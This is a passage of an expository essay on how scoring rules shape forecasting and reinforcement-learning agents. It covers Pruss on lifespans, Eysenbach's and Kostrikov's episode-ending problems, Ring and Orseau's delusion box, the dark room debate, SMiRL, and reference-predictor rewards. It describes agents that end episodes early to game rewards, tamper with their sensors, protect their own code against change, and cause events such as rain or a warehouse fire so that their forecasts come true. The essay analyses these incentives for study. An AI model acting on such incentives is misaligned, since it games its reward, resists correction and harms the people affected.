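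Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. A log-scored agent would have this device without its designer intending it, and the designer might well remove it accidentally by changing a unit of measurement.

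### Random lifespans and honest reports

A separate worry is that an agent that may die at any moment might not keep reporting honestly. In a blog post of 9 April, *Forward-looking scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) considered someone who values their accuracy over a whole lifetime. He proved that if the lifespan is fixed and the person updates correctly on new evidence, the sum of a proper score over every moment of life is itself proper. He suspected that this might fail if the time of death is random.

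The same day, in *Epistemic utilities and death*, he withdrew the suspicion and gave a proof that random death does no harm. Let ℓ be the probability of surviving to the next step, and let q be the forecast that the agent will honestly hold if it survives. Death scores 0. A proper rule guarantees S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for any other report p. Multiplying by ℓ and adding the zero for death gives

ℓ S(q, q) + (1 − ℓ) × 0 ≥ ℓ S(p, q) + (1 − ℓ) × 0

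so the honest report is still at least as good as any other. If the agent has a 60% chance of surviving to forecast a 70% event, it expects 0.6 × (−0.611) = −0.367 from honesty and 0.6 × (−0.765) = −0.459 from exaggerating to 90%.

The proof compares two reports while holding ℓ fixed, so it doesn't establish which ℓ the agent would choose. The agent's expected score from reporting honestly is ℓ G(q), and if G(q) is −0.611, this is highest when ℓ = 0. An agent that will report honestly for as long as it lives can still prefer to die at once. The proof also holds if death scores any number d instead of 0, because the same term, (1 − ℓ)d, is added to the expected score of both reports. But the agent then prefers to live if G(q) is greater than d and to die if it is less.

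If only the forecast the agent holds after surviving counts, the agent also has no reason to be honest about ℓ. It could claim a 99% chance of survival without lowering its score. Pruss points out that including the present moment's score in the lifetime total restores strict propriety, as long as the score for a single moment is strictly proper. His argument also assumes that the agent knows it is alive whenever it is alive, which he notes is not true of people who are asleep.

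Averaging is less reliable when the number of scores is uncertain. In posts from February 2025, Pruss considered someone who wants to maximise the average accuracy of everybody's beliefs but doesn't know how many people exist. Suppose they think 10 people and 1,000 people are equally likely. Their own score makes up a tenth of the average in the first case and a thousandth in the second, so their accuracy matters much more in the first. Under the log score, their best report gives the larger population a probability of about 1%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that averages its scores over a lifetime of either 10 or 1,000 steps and must forecast which.

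Adding up scores across people has a similar fault, because a single decision can affect more people if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose everyone thinks it equally likely that there are 10 or 1,000 other people, and one person then finds evidence that lowers the probability of the larger number to 20%. The others' expected total log score is −324 if she shares the evidence and −144 if she hides it. Sharing does worse because it would mislead 1,000 people if the larger number is correct, and this outweighs the greater likelihood that it would help ten. Pruss takes this as a sign that something is wrong with maximising everybody's total accuracy.

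### The sign of the reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers encountered the effect of the zero point in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to collect reward. Training is divided into episodes, and many simulators end an episode when the agent falls over or finishes its task. The agent then receives no more reward for that episode, which sets the zero point at 0. Two papers from 2018 describe how this affects rewards made from logarithms.

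Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots to learn distinct skills without any task to perform. At the start of each episode, their program picks a skill at random, and a second network tries to guess which one from the states the robot visits. The robot gets a reward when the guess is good:

ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability that the guesser gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability that the program picks it. The first term is the guesser's log score. With 50 equally likely skills, ln p(z) is −3.9, so the second term adds 3.9 to the reward at every step.

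Eysenbach and colleagues subtract log p(z) even though p(z) is fixed. Their appendix concludes that without the subtraction "an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible". For example, suppose a one-legged robot has episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the guesser gives the correct skill a probability of 50% at every step, far above the 2% expected by chance. Without the subtraction, the robot totals −693 by staying upright for the whole episode and close to 0 by falling over immediately, since a fall ends the episode. With the subtraction, staying upright totals about +3,200.

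They also justify the term by imagining that the robot ends up in a state where all its sensors are broken. The guesser could then do no better than chance, so it would score ln(1/N) per step for N skills. Subtracting ln p(z) at each step until the episode ends is equivalent to letting the episode continue forever in that broken state. As discussed earlier, adding a reward at each step has the same effect as lowering the zero point, here to the score for knowing nothing.

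Eysenbach and colleagues argued for this conclusion without running a comparison, and their argument leaves out the bonus the robot also gets for varying its actions. Their one-legged robot learned some skills that made it fall over straight away even with the term in place, so a non-negative reward doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will stay up. They also suggest removing the term for tasks the agent should finish quickly, such as driving a car up a hill.

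*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined a method for teaching an agent to imitate an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns reward by making moves that look like the expert's. Researchers had used several formulas for this reward, including ln D, which is a log score, and −ln(1 − D). Both increase with D, so both give more reward to moves that look more expert. But ln D is always negative, so each further move lowers the agent's total, which can reward stopping, while −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so each further move raises the total, which can reward continuing.

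In a three-state example, the positive formula gives an imitator more reward than the expert for taking a longer route. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator for this imitator gives D = ½ for the step from 1 to 2, D = ⅔ for the step to the goal, and nearly 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the imitator's earns 2.44.

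Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent can do from the sign of the reward alone. They replaced the discriminator with one that gave 0.5 to every move, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing about the expert. A simulated one-legged robot, whose true task rewards it for staying up, still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. But the positive reward hurt performance on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations and no special treatment of episode endings, the agent completely failed to learn the behaviour.

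Kostrikov and colleagues found the stopping problem with a third formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. They report that agents commonly learned to end the episode early to avoid more negative rewards, instead of learning to imitate the expert.

To fix this, they stopped assuming that an ended episode is worth 0. They added a marker for the state after the end and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from the demonstrations. If experts finish quickly, the discriminator learns to treat being finished as expert-like and gives it a good reward. If experts never fall over, it gives having fallen a bad reward. With this change and a more efficient training method, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

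These were small networks in simple simulations, and the method is dated. But the effect of the sign doesn't depend on the size of the network, since a more capable learner would discover sooner how to end the episode. The remedy requires demonstrations of when to stop, so learning a zero point for a forecasting agent this way would take examples of a forecaster stopping at the right time.

### Dropping beliefs and multiplying them

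Philosophers who use scoring rules to measure the value of a person's beliefs face the same choice of zero point. People don't have opinions about everything, so anyone comparing two states of mind has to decide what score to give a missing belief. In *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), Carr worked through the options for someone who gains or loses the ability to consider certain propositions.

If the value of a set of beliefs is minus the sum of their inaccuracies, a missing belief scores the same as a perfectly accurate one. Any belief short of certainty lowers the total, so a person does best by having no opinion on anything uncertain and keeping only beliefs they can't be wrong about, such as logical truths. The log-scored agent stops before the first toss for the same reason.

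Averaging the scores instead of adding them up creates nearly the same incentive. Carr imagines someone who gives 80% to one true proposition and 60% to another. Their Brier losses are 0.04 and 0.16, so forgetting the second proposition would cut their average loss from 0.10 to 0.04. Even without knowing that either proposition is true, they expect to gain by forgetting the second, because their expected losses are 0.16 and 0.24. By the same reasoning, they should then drop the first belief too and keep only beliefs they are certain of.

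The third option is to give every belief a positive score for its distance from falsehood. A missing belief then scores the same as complete certainty in something false, so adding any belief that isn't completely wrong improves the total. Carr finds this easier to accept because it rewards being able to think about more things, but notes that it favours a larger set of beliefs even when the additions are incoherent. It also gives anyone who can make up concepts at will a reason to do so. A log score can't fully implement this option, because no finite bonus per belief outweighs every possible loss.

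Carr objects to dropping beliefs on the grounds that nobody should change their opinion without new evidence, and giving up an opinion is a way of changing it. The last option the paper considers fits this principle better. It gives a missing belief the same score as a completely noncommittal one, so a belief adds value only if it does better than chance. Eysenbach's group used this zero point, which removes any automatic gain from having fewer or more beliefs.

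Its weakness, as Carr acknowledges, is that there may be no unique way to be noncommittal. Suppose someone gives 40% to a car being red, and it is red. If the alternatives are "red" and "not red", a noncommittal belief gives red 50%, and the person's belief scores ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. If they are "red", "blue" and "green", a noncommittal belief gives red 33%, and the person's belief scores +0.18. Whether the belief is worth having therefore depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, just as whether the agent forecasting a position stopped depended on its unit of length.

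Scoring relative to chance also leads to a problem from population ethics. Derek Parfit showed that if adding a life barely worth living always makes the world slightly better, then a large enough population of such lives is better than any smaller population of excellent ones. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* (2019) builds on Carr's version of the problem for beliefs. It compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint, barely accurate hunches about whether particles occupy arbitrary points in space. If total accuracy is the sum of the accuracy of each belief, enough of these hunches are worth more than the wisdom.

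Under the log score, a 99.9% belief in a truth scores 0.692 relative to a 50% guess, and a 50.1% belief in a truth scores 0.002. About 350,000 of these 50.1% hunches, if they all lean the right way, outweigh 1,000 near-certain truths. Someone who holds the hunches can't be sure they all lean the right way and expects only 0.000002 from each, so it takes about 340 million hunches to outweigh the 1,000 truths in expectation. An agent that could easily open new questions would still have a reason to do it.

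Talbot rejects attempts to escape this conclusion by changing only how the scores combine. If beliefs can only do harm, or if only the average score matters, a person who is certain of one truth and has no other beliefs is better off than someone who is almost certain of every truth about the world. If nobody can compare sets of beliefs about different things, knowing everything is no better than knowing that one truth. He concludes that accuracy about some subjects must have little or no value.

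This has a drawback. Talbot argues that the standard accuracy-based case for coherent probabilities fails if some beliefs have no value. A similar problem arises when a designer gives each question a weight in the agent's total score. The total is still proper, but the agent has no incentive to report honestly on a question with zero weight, and very little on one with a tiny weight. Talbot has since written *Epistemic Repugnance Four Ways* (2021) and a book, *The End of Epistemology As We Know It* (2024). According to his University of Colorado Boulder profile page, his current project is to bring the norms of belief into line with what really matters to people.

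Accuracy-based accounts of rational belief can avoid much of this by comparing only sets of beliefs about the same propositions. Talbot notes that Richard Pettigrew has defended this restriction. One can hold that a person with more beliefs is better off without holding that people with fewer are irrational. Carr makes the related point that someone who has never seen red isn't irrational for lacking beliefs about what it is like, because forming them isn't one of her options. But stopping is an option for an agent that can switch itself off, so its utility function has to give stopping a value.

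## Making observations predictable: false inputs and dark rooms

An agent that can't stop, or gains nothing by stopping, can still raise its score by controlling what it observes. It could tamper with its sensors, or go somewhere quiet and stay there. Theorists of universal agents have analysed the first strategy. Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about the second for more than a decade, because an influential theory of the brain seems to imply that animals should use this strategy.

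### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered several variants of the uncomputable agent AIXI. One of these, the prediction-seeking agent, gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It always predicts the observation it considers most likely, and chooses actions that maximise its expected number of correct predictions over a fixed number of future steps.

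This utility is the zero-one score again, so the agent favours predictable situations even though it never states a probability.

The agent also has a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets it alter its observations before it receives them. A camera with a lens cap is a crude example. At each step the agent acts on the outside world and gives the box a program, which transforms the world's next observation. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs only zeros, whatever happens outside.

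Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box because discovering that it exists takes fewer mistakes than learning how the world works. They start from a limit on prediction errors. The agent gives each possible environment a prior weight and discards those that its observations contradict. When it predicts wrongly, the environments that agreed with its prediction had at least as much weight as those that predicted what occurred, so discarding them leaves at most half the remaining weight. After k errors, at most 1/2ᵏ of the original weight is left. The true environment is never discarded, so if its prior weight was 1/1,024, the agent can only ever make ten errors at most.

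The true environment is one of many that contain a delusion box, and their combined prior weight is greater than its own. If the combined weight is 1/8, the same count suggests that about three errors should convince the agent that it probably has a box. This step is looser than the first, since errors also rule out some of the environments with boxes. The agent then programs the box to output a predictable sequence and makes no more errors. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn what the box does.

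The box works just as well under the log score, because an agent that knows the next reading will be zero can honestly assign that reading probability 1.

An agent that receives a reward signal as part of its observations would also use the box, to set that signal to its maximum. But it could leave the rest of its observations unchanged and keep watching the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace all of its input, because it might mispredict anything it lets through.

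### Staying alive while blind

In a second version of the set-up, the agent's code is part of the outside world, which can read and rewrite it. To keep the analysis manageable, Ring and Orseau allow only one alternative to the original code, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and passes the world's observations through the box unaltered. If the world turns the agent into the simpleton, it will receive raw observations from a complicated environment, so most of its predictions will be wrong and its utility will stay low for a long time.

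The agent therefore tries to protect its code, and so behaves much like a survival agent, whose utility is 1 for every step on which its original code is intact. Unlike a survival agent, however, it can only score reliably by blinding itself, which prevents it from watching for threats. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma", because the agent needs information about the world to live longer, but getting that information means making prediction errors.

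How often the agent looks outside the box depends on how dangerous the world is. Suppose it plans 1,000 steps ahead, gets 1 for each step it spends in the box and gets nothing once its code has changed. If it stays blind and has a 0.1% chance of losing its code at each step, it expects about 632 correct predictions. Suppose it can cut the risk to 0.01% by looking outside on one step in twenty, with a wrong prediction each time. It then expects about 904, so it looks. But if the risk is 0.01% without looking, it expects 952 by staying blind. Looking that often would make 50 of its 1,000 predictions wrong, so it couldn't beat 950 even if looking removed the danger completely.

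The agent prefers to keep running because its utility is never negative. But a log-scored agent in the box can at best do as well as it would by stopping, and any doubt about the next reading makes stopping the better choice.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their comparison with the survival agent concerns an agent that already knows its environment and can be changed only into the simpleton. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way but don't prove it.

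### Why animals leave dark rooms

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that all living things minimise free energy, a quantity that is never less than the surprisal of their sensations and is easier to compute. Predictive processing, a related family of theories, holds that the brain's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. Surprisal is the log score with its sign reversed, so an animal that minimises it is maximising a log score. Such an animal has no delusion box, but it ought to find somewhere dark and silent, such as a cave, and stay there, because its sensations would be easy to predict. The dark room problem is to explain why animals don't do this.

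*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a dialogue on this question between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on the animal's model of the world as well as on its sensations. A dark room has low entropy, H(s), but the animal minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. Most animals have evolved models under which a long stay in the dark is improbable, so they find dark rooms surprising and leave. Cave-dwelling animals have different models, so they stay.

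An animal can have lower average surprisal outside a dark room than in it if its model gives darkness a low probability. Its average surprisal (the negative of its expected log score) is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where q is the true distribution of its observations and p is now its model's forecast. In a dark room H(q) is zero, but if the model gives darkness a probability of 10%, the animal's surprisal is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 at every step, all of it KL divergence. In a place that is light nine-tenths of the time, its average surprisal is only 0.325.

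The animal could also stay in the room and learn to expect darkness. Once it predicts darkness with 100% probability, its surprisal there is zero and it has no reason to leave. So Friston's answer works only if some of the animal's expectations don't change with evidence.

An expectation that never changes in response to evidence works as a goal. With p fixed, ln p(x) assigns each outcome a constant value, here −0.105 for light and −2.303 for darkness, so it is an ordinary reward function. The animal would then do best under permanent light, even though its model gives darkness a probability of 0.1. Friston can reply that an animal's model covers whole sequences of sensations. He says models must include wandering from state to state, because animals evolved in a changing world. If the model gives unbroken light a low probability, a permanently lit room is surprising too. But such a model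 has to specify the animal's way of life in some detail.

Thornton thought this left the theory compatible with almost anything. He imagined four robots filming a football match. They all minimise surprise, but each calculates the probabilities of pixels differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot reasons from the way light falls on solid objects, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The second judges pixels by the statistics of the picture itself, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere and wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football matches, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

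Friston answered that for any given environment, one model has the lowest average free energy, and natural selection or a robot designer would favour it. Clark wasn't fully persuaded, because someone must first specify the robots' task and the period to average over. He also pointed out that many kinds of animal live in the same wood, each surviving in its own way.

### Predictions that work as goals

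Defenders of the theory have sometimes treated the dark room problem as settled. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise" and separates it from the question of why animals actively explore.

Sun and Firestone (2020) reopened the question in *The Dark Room Problem*. They first reject the suggestion that hunger would drive the animal out. Citing the philosopher Colin Klein, they note that someone lying in the dark could predict their own hunger perfectly well until they died, so prediction error alone would give them no reason to eat.

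Sun and Firestone grant that an animal would leave a dark room if it predicted that it wouldn't stay in one. But they object that this kind of explanation is available for any behaviour. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't keep still. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false, or true of anything anyone might do.

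Their other objection concerns expectations that resist evidence. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can make the prediction true by drinking or drop it, which may be easier. The prediction guarantees that they drink only if they can't revise it. But people do revise it when they learn that the water is unsafe or when they go on hunger strike.

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) replied that the brain holds some predictions more firmly than others. An animal has such strong innate confidence that its blood sugar will be adequate that even a famine doesn't dislodge it, so the animal looks for food instead of updating the prediction. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths, and isn't, eventually lowers the expectation. In a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily outweigh bodily ones. The paper accepts that on this account there is no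 essential difference between a goal and a prediction.

In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat, so that it meets every bodily expectation. They doubt that anyone would stay even then. They also point out that people sometimes act against their pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash to prevent it, but if the brain acts to fulfil its predictions, that person should drink more. An optimistic prediction, they argue, is one that a person wants to come true, so the theory relies on the desires it was meant to replace.

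Both sides therefore need something besides accurate forecasting to explain why the animal leaves the room, and they disagree about whether to call it a prediction. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated the dark room objection in a book. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replied, much as Friston had to Thornton, that surprise is always relative to a model.

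### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, put more weight on the long run. Leaving a dark room may increase prediction error for a while, but what the animal learns outside helps it to predict better later. They formalise this with expected free energy, the quantity that an agent minimises when it plans ahead in active inference, Friston's theory of action. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, it is

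−EFE = E[ln p(o|C)] + E[KL(beliefs after o ‖ beliefs before o)]

where EFE is the expected free energy of a plan, E is an average over the observations o that the plan may produce, and C stands for the agent's preferences. The first term is a preference term. It is a log score in form, but p(o|C) is the distribution of observations that the agent prefers, and the agent doesn't revise it to fit what it sees. The second term is the expected information gain, which is larger the more the agent expects to learn.

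The two terms get an agent out of a dark room in different ways. Suppose an agent is in a dark room that it knows completely. The room next door is lit, and the agent has never seen it. It has one of two equally likely layouts, and a single look would show which. The table compares an agent whose preferences assign 90% probability to light and 10% to darkness with one that has no preference between them.

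| Situation | Information gain | −EFE if it prefers light | −EFE with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the familiar dark room | 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| Looks into the unexplored lit room | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Stays in the lit room once it knows it | 0 | −0.11 | −0.69 |

The information term makes both agents leave the dark room to look. After that the term is zero everywhere, so the agent without preferences has no more reason to stay in the light than to go back to the dark. The other agent stays out because of its preference term.

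*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accordingly credits the preference term with solving the dark room problem, since a person doesn't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. Seth and colleagues emphasise the information term, which they say arises naturally from the mathematics of planning ahead. But minimising long-run surprisal doesn't always produce this term. An agent that updates its forecasts in a permanently dark room has a surprisal of zero at every step, so no plan can do better over any length of time. Exploring can reduce long-run surprisal only if the room's future is uncertain.

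Mathematically, the information term looks more like a choice. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated active inference into its components and found that other motivations could replace expected free energy without changing much of the rest of the framework. One replacement they considered was empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over its future observations.

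Adding the term also does not make an agent prefer noisy observations. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), a simulated agent has to reach a goal in a set of rooms, and it knows in advance that its observations in one of them are unreliable. It takes a longer path to avoid that room if the observations are unreliable enough, but takes the shorter path when the noise is no higher there than elsewhere.

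Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in any detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not as a testable hypothesis. Sun and Firestone reply that Seth and colleagues never specify how far ahead the brain looks, and that some people seek new experiences when they have little future left to predict, such as a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip.

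In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulated an agent that uses active inference. They blame the paradox mainly on a long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. Inaccurate expectations can serve an animal well if they keep it fed, but they lower a forecaster's expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. Friston's solution to the dark room problem therefore doesn't work for an agent whose only utility is its score. To keep such an agent out of the dark room, its designer would have to add a goal or a reward for learning.

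### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the theory into a training method for artificial agents. At each step, the agent's reward is

ln p(s)

where s is the state it has just reached, and p is a statistical model fitted to the states it has visited so far in the current episode. Familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. The model updates after every step, and the agent can see the model's parameters, so it can learn to act in ways that will make its later states more familiar.

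This reward is a log score, but it favours repetition more than predictability. If a screen alternates between black and white, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern can predict each frame with certainty and score 0 per frame. The model in SMiRL only tracks how often each state has occurred, so it gives each colour 50% and the agent scores −0.69 per frame.

Berseth and colleagues expected the method to work in what they call unstable environments, where disruptive events happen whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up in varied heaps, and an agent can only keep the board looking familiar by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and didn't die. It matched an agent trained directly on a penalty for dying, though its own reward wasn't based on deaths or cleared rows. Agents rewarded for novelty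 built increasingly unusual piles, and their scores got worse.

In two scenarios based on the video game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states reached by a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and an agent that acted at random. The table shows how far the first two agents' entropy differed from the random agent's in some of the games. A negative sum of the two differences indicates an unstable environment.

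| Game | Surprise minimiser | Novelty seeker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| *Space Invaders* | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| *River Raid* | 5.8 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| *Berzerk* | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

In *Berzerk*, even the random agent sees little variety, so a surprise minimiser can score well without learning to do much. Most of the Atari games the researchers examined lacked a clear negative sum, and they expected the method to do poorly on them. They chose their main test environments for being unstable, so their successes don't show how often surprise minimisation would produce useful behaviour elsewhere.

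The method also failed when the agent had to explore first. On a treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward but not to walk properly until the researchers added a reward for novelty. In a haunted house, where enemies chase the agent and the doors move between episodes, the agent didn't explore enough to reach a safe room on the far side. It reached the room when given a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

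As described, the SMiRL tasks gave agents no way to cover or disconnect a sensor. The published procedure also runs each episode for a fixed number of steps, so agents cannot stop early. SMiRL therefore tested what surprise minimisers do when the easiest degenerate strategies are unavailable, and in Tetris the best remaining strategy was to play well.

Berseth and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which observations the designer includes, much as that of Thornton's robots depended on how they assigned probabilities to pixels. They also gave the agent a goal by adding chosen states to its model at the start. When they added a checkerboard pattern before a game of Tetris, the agent arranged its blocks into something closer to a checkerboard. As in Friston's reply, expectations supplied in advance served as preferences. Berseth and colleagues suggest that adding a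 reward for low surprise to some other reward might also discourage unusual behaviour that the designer didn't intend, but they didn't test this.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) reports an experimental result close to a dark room. An agent rewarded for minimising surprise learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved. In another small environment, full of randomly moving butterflies, the same kind of agent learned to catch them, because each catch left less unpredictable movement. An agent rewarded for maximising surprise reached the maze's exit but avoided the butterflies.

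Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to combine the two rewards. One sets a surprise-seeking player against a surprise-avoiding one, which can make training unstable, and the other gives a single agent both sets of skills. Both alternate between the two aims on a fixed schedule. The agent that Hugessen and colleagues propose instead chooses an aim at the start of each episode, favouring the one that has made more difference in the past. It measures this difference as the percentage by which the entropy of the states it visited was above or below a random agent's. For example, if the entropy is 10 for the random agent, 12 when seeking surprise and 4 when avoiding it, the agent will mostly avoid surprise, because a 60% change is larger than a 20% one.

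In the maze, this agent learned to seek surprise and consistently found the exit. The rule assumes that the direction in which the agent has more influence is also the more useful one. In the smaller of two butterfly worlds, pursuing either aim changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the measure gave the agent little basis for choosing the one that led it to catch butterflies.

Seeking surprise also has a degenerate strategy, which researchers call the noisy television problem. An agent rewarded for surprisal can earn reward indefinitely by watching random static on a screen. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) considers a display whose randomness the agent already understands. However patient the agent is, it still earns reward by keeping the display on, although it learns nothing about the world.

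In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar, in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed a single reward that needs no switching. It is the information term of expected free energy minus a penalty for noise:

information gain − λ × irreducible entropy

The irreducible entropy is the uncertainty about the next state that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its world worked, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a closed door with one of two equally likely rooms behind it is worth 0.69, because opening it reveals which room is there. A fair coin that the agent already understands is worth −0.35, because the agent learns nothing from the toss, and a familiar, motionless room is worth 0. The agent therefore opens the door first and prefers the motionless room to the coin.

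The system they built approximates the information gain by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. They also considered measuring disagreement within a set of neural networks, but the networks barely disagreed. They tested the system on small versions of the maze and the butterfly world, and left detailed comparisons with other methods for later work. Their proof that the system switches from exploring to avoiding surprise also depends on an assumption about training that they don't establish.

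Furutanpey and Dustdar observe that Friston and his colleagues avoided the dark room problem by giving the animal innate expectations about how it lives, which a reward without preferences lacks. Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent explores for as long as it has something to learn. Once it understands its surroundings, its actions differ only in their noise penalty, so it moves to the least noisy place it has found, which could be a dark room.

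## Paying for learning instead of predictability

A familiar dark room attracts a log-scored agent because the score is highest when nothing is uncertain. A designer who wants the agent to learn can change the reward, for example by subtracting another forecaster's score, rewarding surprisal instead of penalising it, or rewarding the agent for how far its observations change its beliefs. Any of these changes can get the agent out of the dark room, but each creates something new for it to exploit.

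### Beating a reference predictor

A reference predictor r is a fixed forecaster, such as a table of past frequencies. The designer subtracts its log score from the agent's:

S(p, x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x)

The second term depends only on the outcome, so the rule is still strictly proper. If outcomes follow q, the agent's expected log score is −H(q) − KL(q‖p) and the reference's is −H(q) − KL(q‖r). When the designer subtracts one from the other, the entropies cancel:

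expected score = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

An honest agent has p = q, so its honest expected score is KL(q‖r), the amount by which it expects to beat the reference.

This fixes several problems with the raw log score. An honest agent never expects a negative score, so it has nothing to gain by stopping. The unit of measurement no longer matters, because changing metres to centimetres divides both probability densities by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The agent earns points only by predicting better than r, so it gains nothing by sitting in a dark room if r also predicts darkness with certainty. It also loses nothing by watching a fair coin if r gives heads and tails equal probability too.

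Problems arise when the agent can change q. KL(q‖r) is convex in q, so it is highest when some outcome is certain. Making outcome x certain gives a value of −ln r(x), which is largest for the outcome least likely under r. Suppose the weatherman from earlier works in a desert, where the local record gives r = (0.99, 0.01) for dry and rainy days.

| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the weather alone and knows only what r knows | 0 |
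| Prevents rain | 0.010 |
| Buys an instrument that reveals the weather in advance | 0.056 |
| Makes rain as likely as not | 1.614 |
| Makes rain certain | 4.605 |

Making it rain adds 82 times as much to the agent's score as a perfect instrument does. If r instead gives a 1% chance to a warehouse burning down this year, the agent scores 4.6 by predicting the fire and starting it. The raw log score is the same whether the agent guarantees a fire or guarantees that there is none, and preventing a fire is usually easier, but subtracting the reference score makes the agent favour starting one.

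The designer can remove this preference by choosing an r that gives all n outcomes the same probability. The reward is then the raw log score plus the bonus of ln n per step discussed earlier. The agent earns the same amount for being certain of any outcome, including the darkness of the dark room. The more accurately r predicts the normal course of events, the less the agent earns by keeping things normal and the more it earns by disrupting them. The designer can at least cap the reward. If r gives every outcome a probability of at least 1%, for example, no forecast can earn more than 4.6.

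Letting the reference learn, so that it expects rain after a few weeks of artificial rain, doesn't stop an agent that can calculate the reference's probabilities, r. When there are two possible outcomes, at least one has a probability of at most 50% under r. By always causing that outcome, the agent earns at least about 0.693 per step, whatever r has learned. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such a sequence in a proof about Solomonoff's prior, an idealised predictor that considers every program that might have produced the data. This predictor eventually learns any sequence that a computer can generate. If a computer could also calculate the predictor's probabilities, it could generate a sequence by picking the less likely digit every time, and the predictor would never learn it. This contradiction shows that no computer can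 calculate the prior. Any reference that a designer can run must be computable, so it lacks this protection.

### Rewarding surprise

The second option is to reverse the sign and pay the agent −ln p(x). If the agent chooses its own report, this rewards lying. An agent that is certain of darkness could give darkness a probability of one in a million and collect 13.8 points when darkness came. So the forecast has to come from a fixed procedure. In the theoretical work it is a Bayesian mixture:

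ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Each ν is an environment the agent considers possible, w(ν) is the probability it currently gives ν, and ν(e) is the probability of observation e in ν. Bayes' rule updates the weights w after each observation, and the agent chooses only its actions.

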